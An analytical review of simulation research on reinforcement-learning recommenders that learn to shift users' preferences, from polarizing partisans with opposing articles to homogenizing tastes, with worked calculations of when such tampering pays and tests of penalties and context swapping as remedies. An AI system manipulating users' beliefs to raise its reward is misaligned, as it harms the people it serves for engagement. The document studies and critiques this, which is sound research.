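The theorem also assumes that the state and the action determine the probabilities of what happens next. This assumption may not hold here, because the hidden preferences make the feed a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

The guarantee can still hold when some information is hidden. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives two conditions for a summary of the past (an "agent state") to be as good as the full history. The summary must predict the expected reward of each action as well as the full history does, and it must predict its own next value equally well. In the news feed, these reduce to one condition, because whether the user clicks determines both the reward and the next values of the six counts. The counts meet this condition if any two sessions with the same counts have the same chance of a click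 on the next article.

If preferences never changed, each type of user would click on each source at a fixed rate. The evidence about a user's type would then depend only on how many articles from each source they had clicked on and ignored. The order would not matter, just as the order of heads and tails does not matter when estimating a coin's bias.

The polarization rule breaks this. Suppose the recommender has shown two left-wing articles, one of which the user clicked on, and seven right-wing articles, all ignored. Here are two ways in which a session could reach that record, with the chances worked out by Bayes' rule for the five training users and p fixed at 1.055:

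| Order of events | Chance that the user is left-wing | Chance of a click on the next left-wing article |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a left-wing article, ignores seven right-wing articles, ignores a left-wing article | 79% | 44% |
| Ignores a left-wing article, ignores seven right-wing articles, clicks on a left-wing article | 88% | 47% |

The two sessions have identical counts but should lead to different predictions. A left-wing user who has just seen seven right-wing articles is unusually likely to click on a left-wing one, so ignoring it then is stronger evidence that the user isn't left-wing than ignoring it at the start. The recommender has no record of the order, so it has to treat the two sessions alike.

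So the effect that makes tampering possible also keeps the state from being strictly Markov, and the theorem does not apply as stated. If p were fixed at 1, the six counts would contain everything relevant and the theorem's guarantee would hold exactly, but the paper does not include that control run.

### How much does this matter?

The difference between 44% and 47% is small, although this is only one record and gives only some idea of the scale. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, noted that Q-learning works well despite small violations of the Markov requirement, but warned that the estimates can oscillate forever in some simple environments.

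In a newer, more precise result, Kara and Yüksel prove that Q-learning can converge even when the state is not Markov, if the learning rates shrink in the right way, every state-action pair keeps occurring, and the long-run averages of what follows each pair settle down. The table then converges to the optimal values of a substitute Markov decision process whose probabilities are those averages. For the example's record, the substitute process has a single probability of a click on the next left-wing article, averaged over all the orders of events that led to that record during training.

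The averages depend on how the learner explored. A recommender that tries sources at random produces a different mixture of orders from one that tends to start with left-wing articles. The table's final values, and possibly the policy, therefore depend partly on the exploration method. Sinha and colleagues find the same dependence for a variant of Q-learning with an added term that keeps the policy partly random. Both papers analyse learners with a fixed way of exploring. Their theorems do not directly cover the many practical learners that explore less over time and favour their current best guess, because the mixture shifts as those learners learn.

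A learner that converges on a substitute problem can end up with a worse policy. Kara and Yüksel give the example of a machine that may break down and that an operator can pay to repair. The faults tend to last, and a repair fails while the fault is still present. A Q-learner that observes only whether the machine is currently working learns to repair it whenever it is broken, at a long-run discounted cost of about 1.66. A learner that also remembers the previous step waits to repair the machine until it has been broken for two steps in a row, and its cost is about 1.59. The first learner converges, but its policy costs about 4% more than the second learner's.

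Two further weaknesses of Q-learning in partially observed problems do not affect the news feed. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) points out that the method learns one fixed rule for all time steps, while a rule that varies over time may do better when the state is not Markov. Plain Q-learning also ends up with a deterministic policy, and Sinha and colleagues note that in some problems a randomized policy can beat every deterministic one. In the feed, the counts of articles shown always add up to the number of recommendations so far, so the recommender can already follow a different rule at each step. For the same reason, no record comes up twice in a session. At any record, the expected reward is then a weighted average of the rewards for each possible choice, so randomizing cannot beat the best single choice.

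The order of events is still lost, and training is finite. Evans and Kasirzadeh's claim that the algorithm provably converges to the optimal policy is therefore too strong, although Q-learning probably gets close.

The lack of a guarantee that Q-learning finds an optimal policy hardly matters for the main finding. The recommender did learn to tamper, and showing that it can do so doesn't require proving that its policy is optimal. The guarantee would have been essential if the recommender had not tampered. Its absence matters more for the comparison with the baseline, where a near-tie could be due either to the low value of tampering or to imperfect learning.

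### Retraining and new users

The 10,000 evaluation sessions per user measure the behaviour of one trained table very precisely, but another training run could have produced a different table. Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore retrained the recommender several times. They report that it consistently learned the same policy, with small variations, and conclude that tampering is a likely result of training in this environment. They do not give the number of runs. But if training produced harmless policies half the time, even five or six runs would be unlikely to all produce tampering policies.

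They also tested the trained recommender on four users who were not in the training population, again with 10,000 sessions each:

| New user | Chance of clicking on a left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely left | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Left anti-centrist | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Right anti-centrist | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Extremely right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

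The same three phases appeared for all of them. The anti-centrists are the more interesting cases because they click on one in five articles from the opposing side and hardly ever on centrist ones, a combination no training user had.

Evans and Kasirzadeh take this as evidence that the behaviour is robust, and to some extent it is. But the recommender's only information about users was their clicks. A strong-left user who happens to click on half of the left-wing articles leaves the same record as an extremely left user with an average session, so the recommender treats the two alike. The new users mostly lead it to parts of the table it had already learned.

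The test varies users' initial tastes but not the polarization rule, so all four new users react to opposing articles in the same way as the partisans in training. A harder test would include a left-wing user whom right-wing articles leave unchanged or make more moderate. The trained recommender could not recognize such a user from the early clicks, so it would probably show them a run of right-wing articles as usual and lose clicks. Retraining on a population with many such users could well produce a different policy.

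### The limits that the authors state

Evans and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the simulation is abstract compared with an industrial recommender. They write that it was valuable for showing that a recommender *can* exploit tampering, but less useful for understanding how tampering would appear in a real context. They note that experiments on actual users would raise ethical questions, and suggest more realistic simulations as the next step.

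Evans and Kasirzadeh suggest improvements that indicate much of what their experiment leaves out. Future simulations could offer a wider range of sources, including non-political ones. The simulated users could have more complex tastes, which might also change during a session for reasons unrelated to the recommender. In the current simulation, the recommender causes every change in a user, which makes the effect of a recommendation unusually easy to learn. They also suggest longer sessions and effects on users that more closely match those measured in real people.

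They also want someone to repeat the experiment with deep Q-learning, because they believe most industrial reinforcement-learning recommenders use it. They had already described the state with a few numbers so that a neural network could take it as input. A network estimates a record's value partly from similar records, so it would not need to visit each of the hundreds of thousands of final records. But it would lack even the table's imperfect guarantee.

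## When does pushing a simulated user to the extreme pay?

Pushing a partisan to the extreme is worthwhile if the extra clicks later in the session outnumber the clicks that the recommender loses while it shows opposing content. In the simulated feed, both amounts depend on a few numbers that Evans and Kasirzadeh chose, so we can calculate the answer without training anything. The results below come from arithmetic on their published settings and do not appear in their paper.

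### The strong-left user

The strong-left user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Suppose the recommender already knows which user it has, and fix the polarization factor p at its mean of 1.055. If the recommender shows k right-wing articles first and left-wing articles for the rest of the 30, the expected number of clicks is

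0.1k + (30 − k) × min(0.75, 0.4 × 1.055^k)

The first term is the number of clicks on the right-wing articles. The second is the number of left-wing articles times the user's raised chance of clicking on each, which cannot exceed 0.75.

| Right-wing articles shown first | Chance of a click on each left-wing article afterwards | Clicks on right-wing articles | Clicks on left-wing articles | Total |
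|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.7 | 13.4 | 14.1 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 1.1 | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

For the strong-left user, the best plan is to open with eleven right-wing articles in a row, which brings 2.8 more clicks (23%) than showing only left-wing articles. For the moderate-left user, the best plan opens with fourteen and raises expected clicks from 9.0 to 11.6. The 0.75 limit makes little difference. With the limit of 1.0 from the paper's formal definition, the best plan for the strong-left user would open with fourteen right-wing articles and bring 14.9 clicks.

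The right-wing articles belong at the start. Each brings 0.1 expected clicks whenever it appears, but it raises the user's chance of clicking only on the left-wing articles that come after it, so moving one earlier never loses clicks. The plan leaves out centrist articles because this user clicks on them as rarely as on right-wing ones, and they don't polarize anyone.

"Extreme" here means clicking more, not being easier to predict. At the start, the strong-left user has a 60% chance of ignoring the next left-wing article. After seven right-wing articles, the user has a 58% chance of clicking on the next left-wing article. The recommender has gained 2.1 expected clicks, although the user's response to each left-wing article is now slightly harder to predict.

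### The break-even points

Recommending a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one initially lowers expected clicks by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1. It then raises expected clicks on each later left-wing article by 0.4 × 0.055 = 0.022. Dividing 0.3 by 0.022 gives 13.6, so the recommender needs 14 later left-wing recommendations to recover the loss. The right-wing article therefore increases total expected clicks only if at least 15 recommendations remain, including the article itself.

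Considering a single opposing article is enough to decide whether tampering increases clicks at all. In sessions of up to 30 recommendations, the net gain in clicks from each additional opposing article is smaller than from the one before, so if the first reduces total clicks, showing more reduces them further.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for the polarization factor. At the start of a session, 29 recommendations follow the first, so the article pays if

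29 × 0.4 × (p − 1) > 0.3

which requires p to be greater than about 1.026. Evans and Kasirzadeh's range for p runs from 1.01 to 1.10, so it includes values at which polarizing this user would be a waste of clicks and values at which it would be very profitable:

| Polarization factor p | Best number of opposing articles | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 1.03 | 4 | 12.1 |
| 1.055 | 11 | 14.8 |
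| 1.10 | 7 | about 18 |

At 1.03, the best tampering policy gains a tenth of a click per session. At 1.10, it gains 50% more than that, and it needs fewer opposing articles because the user reaches the limit sooner.

The discount factor has a threshold too. Suppose the session never ends. The recommender still gives up 0.3 clicks now, and the later gains are worth

0.022 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.022 × γ / (1 − γ)

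This exceeds 0.3 only if γ is greater than about 0.93. In a session of 30 recommendations, γ would have to exceed about 0.94 because the gains stop sooner. The paper's value of 0.999 is well above both thresholds. With γ at 0.9, the same learning method in the same feed would not earn more discounted reward by polarizing this user.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses "opportunity cost" to mean the reward that a system gives up while it is influencing a person. In the paper's main example, an AI system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points on the first conspiracy item because Bob hates it, and gains 100 on each later one because by then he likes them. Its total is positive from the third item on. With the strong-left user, the system takes much longer to recover the lost reward because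 one opposing article changes that user only slightly.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for simple models in which a person can switch from one set of preferences to another but not back. If the average long-run reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will have an incentive to cause the switch. The simulated feed has more than two sets of preferences, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly, but the same reasoning applies. Showing the strong-left user twelve opposing articles permanently raises their expected clicks per left-wing article from 0.4 to 0.75. In a session of 100 recommendations, that would raise expected clicks from 40 to 67.

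But a longer horizon does not always favor influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step, while influencing them loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, then one point less at each later step. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. The simulated partisans, by contrast, never tire of their own side's content, so once a session is long enough for tampering to earn more, making it longer only increases the gain.

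### The cost of finding out who the user is

The trained recommender cannot achieve a gain of 2.8 clicks, because it first has to identify which user it is serving. If it guessed instead, mistook the strong-right user for the strong-left one, and stuck to the plan of eleven right-wing articles and nineteen left-wing ones, it would get 6.3 clicks. Showing that user only right-wing articles would get 12.

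*Influencing Bandits* (2024) studies a related problem, in which a recommender tries to shape the preferences of a whole population without knowing how likely users are to enjoy each item. One of its methods is Explore-then-Commit, in which the recommender first experiments and then settles on the choice that looks best. In that paper, the recommender can observe each user's type but has to learn the response rates. In the news feed, the type is hidden as well, so the recommender has to do some experimenting in every session, even after training.

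While the recommender experiments, it loses clicks and uses up time in which a more polarized user would have clicked more. If it spends the first seven recommendations finding out who the user is, roughly the first quarter of the session, as in the paper's plots, it has 23 left. The best plan for the strong-left user is then seven right-wing articles followed by sixteen left-wing ones. The resulting session is very close to the three-phase pattern that Evans and Kasirzadeh observed.

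Over those 23 recommendations, however, polarizing the user gains only 0.8 clicks instead of 2.8. The plan brings 10.0 expected clicks, compared with 9.2 for showing only left-wing articles. If identifying the user took ten recommendations, the gain would be 0.3, and if it took fifteen, the gain would be almost zero.

If the seven test recommendations were four left-wing articles and three centrist ones, they would bring 1.9 clicks, for a total of about 11.9. A recommender that knew the user's type and never polarized them would get 12.0, so in this reconstruction the clicks lost while identifying the user's type offset the entire gain from tampering. The reconstruction is crude, because a good policy would test users with articles it expected them to like, stop testing once it had seen enough, and sometimes misidentify the user's type. With seven left-wing articles as the test, the total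 would be 12.8.

### The baseline polarizes users by accident

The paper's simple baseline recommends ten random articles, then chooses the rest based on click rates. With the strong-left user, the ten random articles get 2.1 expected clicks and raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing content to about 0.48. If the baseline then always chose left-wing articles, the remaining twenty would get 9.6 expected clicks, for a total of about 11.7.

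The true figure is probably lower. In about one in five sessions, the strong-left user ignores every left-wing article among the first ten. If the user has clicked on anything else by then, the baseline never recommends left-wing content again, because a source with one click will always have a higher click rate than a source with none.

Even so, 11.7 is close to the 11.9 in the reconstruction above, which helps explain why Evans and Kasirzadeh found that the two recommenders received similar rewards. The baseline also gains clicks from polarization. If opposing articles had no effect on anyone, it would get at most 10.0 clicks from this user, so its accidental polarization adds as many as 1.7 clicks, about twice the 0.8 that the learner gains by polarizing the user after seven test recommendations. The baseline is a fair standard for a good score, but it does not measure what a recommender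 would score without polarizing anybody.

The near-tie could also be partly due to poor learning. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an earlier finding that, when part of the state is hidden, the best policy can be arbitrarily better than the best fixed rule based on what the learner can observe. The possible shortfall is much smaller in the news feed. With p at its mean, even a policy that knows the user's type from the start can expect at most 14.8 clicks from the strong-left user, and a policy that has to learn the type must get fewer.

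### The designers' numbers decide the answer

The polarization rule makes partisans click more on their own side's content and penalizes the recommender very little for it. Small changes to the rule would reverse the result.

The most important change is to let users leave. Suppose that each right-wing article had a 3% chance of making the strong-left user close the app, while left-wing articles never did. At the start of a session, showing the first right-wing article would still bring an expected net gain of 0.34 clicks from polarization. But it would also carry a 3% chance of losing 12.2 future clicks, an expected loss of 0.37. The recommender would therefore do better to show only left-wing articles. On a real platform, 3% does not sound high for a political article the user disagrees with, although the actual figure would have to be measured.

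Fading would have a similar effect. If 7% of the change in the user wore off with each later recommendation, the reward gained from showing an opposing article at the start of the session would no longer make up for the reward lost by showing it.

The rule also doesn't lower any of the user's other click probabilities, but this matters less. Even if the first right-wing article made the strong-left user stop clicking on right-wing articles altogether, the plan of eleven such articles would lose only one expected click and would still get 13.8.

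This makes it hard to treat the learned policy as a discovery about polarization. Evans and Kasirzadeh chose the click probabilities, the factor p, the session length and the discount factor, which together determine before training begins whether tampering is the best policy. With p at its mean and γ at 0.999, a recommender that can identify partisans quickly enough earns more reward by tampering with them than by leaving them alone.

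The problem is common in this kind of research. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) concludes from its review of recommender studies that modelling choices "critically shape simulation outcomes". *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), a position paper, argues that simulations of recommenders should meet the standards of empirical experiments, and that widely differing and poorly documented methods have made their results hard to interpret, generalize and replicate.

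By that standard, the obvious omission is a dose-response test. Evans and Kasirzadeh could have varied p, as pharmacologists vary the dose of a drug to find where its effect begins. Based on the arithmetic, a recommender trained with p at 1.02 should show partisans opposing content only as far as it helps to identify them, since polarizing even moderate partisans yields a net gain only when p is above about 1.023. A recommender trained with p at 1.10 should polarize partisans quickly and clearly beat the baseline. If the run of opposing articles also appeared at 1.02, something other than the incentive to tamper would have to be causing it.

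### What the learning experiment adds

The recommender learned the tampering strategy from its click records alone, with no information about the polarization rule. A calculation can show that this strategy earns more reward, but not whether an ordinary learning method will find it.

Finding it was hard because the signal is weak. Showing the strong-left user one opposing article at the start of a session adds about 0.34 expected clicks, but the total clicks in a session have a standard deviation of about 2.7. An analyst comparing sessions with and without the article would need about 500 of each to detect the difference at two standard errors. The recommender had to detect differences like this one while its own policy was still changing and the program was mixing five kinds of user at random.

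The experiment does not show how often learning would succeed when the gain is smaller. A learner might still find a small incentive on a large platform, which has far more than 500 sessions to learn from.

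## Do other simulated recommenders learn the same behaviour?

Some do, but only where changing users brings in more reward. In the study most similar to Evans and Kasirzadeh's, a recommender rewarded for clicks left fewer users at the political extremes than there were at the start. The results differ mostly because researchers wrote different rules for how their simulated users behave, especially for when they click.

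### A feed with attraction, repulsion and departures

Evans and Kasirzadeh's experiment inspired a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022). Sparr gives each simulated user a single political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right). The starting beliefs cluster around −0.5 and 0.3, and all lie between −0.8 and 0.8. The recommender chooses among seven categories of content, from far left to far right, each covering an equal part of the scale.

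An article can either attract or repel a user. If d is the article's position minus the user's belief, the belief shifts in proportion to

d(1 − d²)

An article less than 1 away from the user's position pulls the user towards it, and a more distant one pushes the user away. For a user at −0.5, a typical far-left article (at about −0.86) gives −0.31, and a typical far-right article (at about 0.86) gives −1.14. Both move the user to the left, but the far-right article moves them more than three times as far.

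Sparr also scales this shift by how malleable the user is, and a shift towards an extreme shrinks as the user gets closer to it. The shift also depends on how much the user has clicked so far. It is zero for someone who has never clicked, because Sparr assumes that people do not yet trust a new platform. A recommender in Sparr's simulation would therefore achieve little by opening a session with a run of opposing articles, which is the best plan for a known partisan in the feed of Evans and Kasirzadeh.

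Users may also leave once their satisfaction falls below a threshold. Each ignored article lowers a user's satisfaction by a few percent, and each click raises it. Under random recommendations, users start to leave after about 30 articles, and all have left by about the 80th.

The recommender is a deep Q-network, the kind of learner that Evans and Kasirzadeh hoped someone would test. Its input is the last 100 recommendations, in order, and whether the user clicked on each. The six counts used in the original experiment left out this order. The recommender gains 1 point when the user clicks and loses 1 point when the user leaves, over sessions of up to 500 recommendations.

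### What the click-rewarded recommender did

Sparr trained this recommender with three different rewards. The first version earned a point for any click, the second only for clicks on far-left or far-right content, and the third only for clicks on content in the three middle categories. For comparison, Sparr ran a random recommender and a baseline that sampled the categories for 25 recommendations and then always showed the one with the highest click rate. All five served the same 1,000 simulated users.

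| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 100% |
| Simple baseline | 0.61 | 20% |
| Rewarded for any click | 0.60 | 15% |
| Rewarded only for far-left and far-right clicks | 0.59 | 18% |
| Rewarded only for lean-left, centre and lean-right clicks | 0.51 | 23% |

The version that earned points for any click gathered users around −0.5 and 0.25. By the end, no users were far-right and relatively few were far-left. Sparr notes that one could still call this polarization, since the average distance between users grew, but there were fewer extreme views overall.

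The version rewarded for extreme clicks drove users to about −0.8 and 0.8. It first showed moderately partisan users moderate content from their own side, which built up the clicks that make a user easier to influence, and then switched to extreme content. It also showed far-left articles to some lean-right users. Under Sparr's rule, those articles push most of these users further right, so this recommender did use the tactic from the original experiment. It did worst with centrists, about half of whom left.

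The click-rewarded recommender could have used the same strategy on the same users, but the strategy was not useful to it. When a learner doesn't tamper, it is often hard to tell why, because it may just not have found the strategy. Here the second version did find it, so a network of the same kind could learn it, although Sparr trained that version for much longer (a million episodes, compared with 150,000 training iterations for the click-rewarded one).

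### Why extreme users were not worth more

In Sparr's feed, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the article and the user's belief. A user at 0.8 who sees an article at 0.8 is as likely to click as an equally open-minded user at 0 who sees an article at 0. Extreme beliefs don't make users more likely to click, so the recommender gets no extra clicks by moving users to the extremes.

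The click rates in the table support this. After the second version moved most of its users to the extremes, it got 0.59 clicks per recommendation, nearly the same as the click-rewarded version's 0.60. If departing users left halfway through the session on average, the two versions got about 268 and 278 clicks per user. A recommender that polarized everyone would have lost about 3% of its clicks.

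Other researchers have used both kinds of click rule. In *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024), the chance that a user engages depends only on distance, as in Sparr's thesis. In *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024), the chance of a click is

½ + ½xp

where x is the user's opinion and p the article's position, both between −1 and 1. Neither paper uses reinforcement learning, but the two rules show how much depends on this one choice. The table gives the chance of a click on the best possible article for each user:

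| User's opinion | Distance rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (centrist) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 (extreme) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Making a centrist extreme doubles their clicks under the product rule but doesn't change how often they click under the distance rule. The rule of Evans and Kasirzadeh is similar to the product rule, since their polarized partisans click more. All three rules have a causal path from article through opinion to click.

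Both rules sound plausible. Committed partisans may read more political news than moderates do, which would favour something like the product rule, but finding out whether they do requires data on real people, not a simulation. Retraining Sparr's recommender with the product rule instead of the distance rule, with everything else unchanged, would be an easy and informative experiment.

### Did it really have no incentive to shift beliefs?

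Sparr says the belief shifts under the click-rewarded recommender are small because it "has no incentive to shift user preferences". This is right about the extremes but too strong in general.

A user at −0.43 is on the border between the left and lean-left categories. Each category is about 0.29 wide, and the recommender chooses an article's category but not its exact position. Articles in the left category are on average 0.14 away from this user. If the user's belief moved to the middle of that category, at −0.57, the average distance would fall to 0.07, and the user would click more often. The recommender therefore gets more reward when beliefs move to the middle of a category, so it has an instrumental control incentive on them by the definition of Everitt and colleagues.

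A recommender loses no clicks by exploiting this incentive, because the articles that pull users to the middle of a category are the ones they were already most likely to click on. A myopic recommender would show those articles too. The simple baseline, which does no planning, also concentrated users in seven narrow bands of belief, presumably one for each category.

This also suggests a different explanation for where users ended up. Sparr points out that −0.5 and 0.25 are close to the two peaks in the starting population, but they are also fairly close to the middles of the left and lean-right categories (−0.57 and 0.29). The category explanation has the advantage of also covering the other two versions. The version rewarded for moderate clicks gathered most users around −0.25 and 0.25, near the middles of the lean-left and lean-right categories. The version rewarded for extreme clicks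 gathered them near 0.8 on either side. The middle of the outermost category is 0.86, but Sparr's rule weakens outward shifts near the extremes, so the pulls in the two directions balance at about 0.82.

The disappearance of far-right users needs another explanation, since the middle of the far-right category should be as good for the recommender as the middle of any other. One possibility is that the recommender did better with fewer groups of users to tell apart, which would be a mild form of tampering. Another is that it had not learned to serve far-right users. In Sparr's starting distribution, only about 5% of users are far left and fewer than 2% far right, so the recommender had little data on them and little reward to gain from serving them. On average it never showed anyone extreme content. Sparr reports that the extreme users clicked less and left more often as a result, which seems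 to fit the second explanation better.

Retraining the recommender on users with fixed beliefs would settle the question. If it still avoided extreme content, its policy would not depend on changing beliefs. The thesis does not report such a run.

### Users who become easier to predict

Russell's original version of the hypothesis was that changed users are more predictable. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, presents a simulation built around that idea.

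This simulation represents each user's preference and each item of content as a direction on a circle, with no political left or right. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. At each step the recommender offers a mixture of content and the user must pick something from it, so the recommender can raise engagement only by getting users to pick items that suit them better.

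How reliably users do so depends on where their preference lies. Users at 270° choose much less randomly than users at 80°. The paper's choice rule implies that, from an evenly mixed selection, a user at 80° would pick items with an average engagement of about 0.45, compared with about 0.86 for a user at 270°. The average is higher at 270° because the user chooses more consistently, not because they are more enthusiastic in general.

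In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users' preferences change because users adapt to what they expect to see, an idea taken from an economic theory of "chosen preferences". Users expect future content to resemble whatever is most common in the current selection, and they drift towards preferences that such content would satisfy, while still giving most weight to their present ones. A recommender can therefore shift users' preferences by showing them a lot of the content that will be easy to serve later. Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender, by contrast, had to show partisans content they disliked.

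The users start with preferences around 130°. If they receive random recommendations, they drift towards 80°. Carroll and colleagues used the same learning method to train one recommender to value long-run reward (a discount factor of 0.99) and another to value only immediate reward (a discount factor of 0). The first drove users' preferences to around 270°. The second pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

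Carroll and colleagues scored each user's choices against three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at the time, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call "natural" preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement at the time | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
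| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-run training increased engagement by 31%, but engagement doesn't measure whether the items suited users' original tastes. A score of −0.08 means that, judged by those tastes, users would have got nothing out of the items they ended up choosing.

Apart from the original experiment, this is the clearest case of a recommender changing its users because doing so increases its reward. The learner, the users and the mechanism are all different, so the behaviour does not depend on a quirk of Q-learning or of the polarization rule. The result is weaker evidence about how common such behaviour would be. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that not all real settings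 will have this property. They also gave the recommender running estimates of each user's preferences, calculated with the simulation's true rules. These estimates sped up training, and Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender had no equivalent.

Users who started out with similar tastes all shifted to the same new tastes, which is also not polarization in the usual sense. A recommender can be tampering just as much when it makes everyone alike as when it drives people apart.

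### What the penalty did

The penalized recommenders in the table earned the equally weighted sum of all three scores as reward. In an invented example, one item scores 0.9 by the user's current preferences, −0.2 by their initial ones and 0.1 by their natural ones, for a total of 0.8. Another scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 1.6. The ordinary recommender earns more from the first item, and the penalized one earns more from the second. Moving a user's preferences somewhere new therefore increases the penalized recommender's reward only if the gain in engagement exceeds the loss on the other two scores.

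With the penalty, the long-run recommender's score by initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and its users stayed much closer to where they had started. This improvement is unsurprising because the penalized recommender trained on these same scores.

The penalty reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. This is below the 5.71 of the unpenalized myopic recommender, so a company that had adopted long-run training to increase engagement would lose all it had gained and a little more. Penalizing the myopic recommender raised its engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. This can happen because a recommender that looks only at the next choice does not maximize total engagement, and Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour under the penalty somewhat arbitrary.

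The choice of standards is also open to question. Scoring by initial preferences discourages any change, even change the person would welcome, and the authors say they would not want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static. The "natural" preferences are those that develop under random recommendations, which are a convenient but imperfect stand-in for life without a recommender.

Real platforms can't observe users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with a learned model of the users. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen, then trained new recommenders using only that network. When tested on the true simulated users, the recommender trained without a penalty scored 6.40 on engagement and −1.24 when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalized recommender scored 5.48 and 5.61. A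 recommender can thus learn to shift users' preferences from only a model fitted to past behaviour, and the same model can be used to limit this.

The learned model was less accurate at measuring harm. It estimated that the first unpenalized long-run recommender would score 1.28 by users' initial preferences, but the true score was −0.08. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, but someone who relied on the estimated score would have concluded that users were getting some of what they originally wanted. The method also assumes that the designers know how people choose among items given their preferences. Carroll and colleagues found that it tolerated some error in this assumption, but its estimates worsened as the error grew.

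### When training selects for changed users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed, a year before Evans and Kasirzadeh's preprint, that even a myopic recommender can learn to change its users, depending on how it is trained. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* distinguishes between an incentive that exists and one that a particular learner responds to. An incentive is "hidden" if changing the users would improve performance but the learner does not pick up on this. A change to the training procedure can reveal the incentive to the learner, even if the measure of performance stays the same.

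They examined population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, usually with small random changes to their settings. Each program may be trained only to get its next prediction right, but the selection favours programs that happen to have made their own later predictions easier.

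Krueger and colleagues first tested this in what they call unit tests, environments so simple that it is obvious whether a learner has responded to the incentive. In one, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it one extra point in the next round. This is a minimal form of tampering, because the program accepts a loss now to change the situation to its later advantage. A program with a discount factor of 0 should never cooperate.

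With population-based training, programs often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent selection, but they practically never did without it. A program that switches to defecting scores well for one round and then badly for as long as it keeps defecting, so selection tends to remove it.

Plain Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 also failed in 10 of 30 runs, without any population. The program had no information about its previous move. Whenever it switched to defecting, it gained once and then kept losing points, which lowered its estimate for defecting until it went back to cooperating. This happened only when Krueger and colleagues arranged the starting conditions, and otherwise the program always learned to defect. Even so, the result shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour when part of the state is hidden, as it is in a news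 feed.

Their content-recommendation environment has ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender is an ordinary neural network that learns to predict which article a user will click on, and the top recommendation then changes two things. The user becomes more interested in that type of article. Users of the same type also become more likely to come back, by an amount that depends on how much they like what they saw. In symbols, if a user of type x sees article type y at the top,

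loyalty of x increases by 0.03 × (interest of x in y)

interest of x in y increases by 0.003

after which the program rescales the interests of x so that their overall size stays the same.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using 20 recommenders in each trial. In both conditions, one type of user typically came to dominate the platform after a few hundred steps. The environment therefore produces large changes with either training method, which they say they designed it to do. But population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner and made both the audience and its interests change faster. It also increased the total change in interests.

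More accurate recommenders might cause more change in users just because they show people what they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less change in users than ordinary training below 60% accuracy, and with more change above it. This supports their interpretation that selection had revealed the incentive, at least for the more accurate recommenders. The pattern also depended on the settings, holding when the types of user started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

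### A remedy that failed in the recommender

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. The designers rotate the programs among copies of the environment, so that each one moves on before it can benefit from the changes it caused. If a program gives up a point to improve its situation, the next program to arrive gets the reward. At the selection step, the program that gave up the point therefore has a poor score and its successor has a good one.

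In the unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping did not work in the content-recommendation environment. It made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed when population-based training was used, and mainly made learning worse when it wasn't.

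The paper's explanation is that the copies of the environment become less alike over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, all copies have the same rules and differ at most in the last move. In the recommender, each copy soon has an audience with its own interests, and a program that has adapted to one audience is then moved to another. Real audiences also differ from each other, so the failure in the recommender is more relevant to actual platforms than the success in the prisoner's dilemma.

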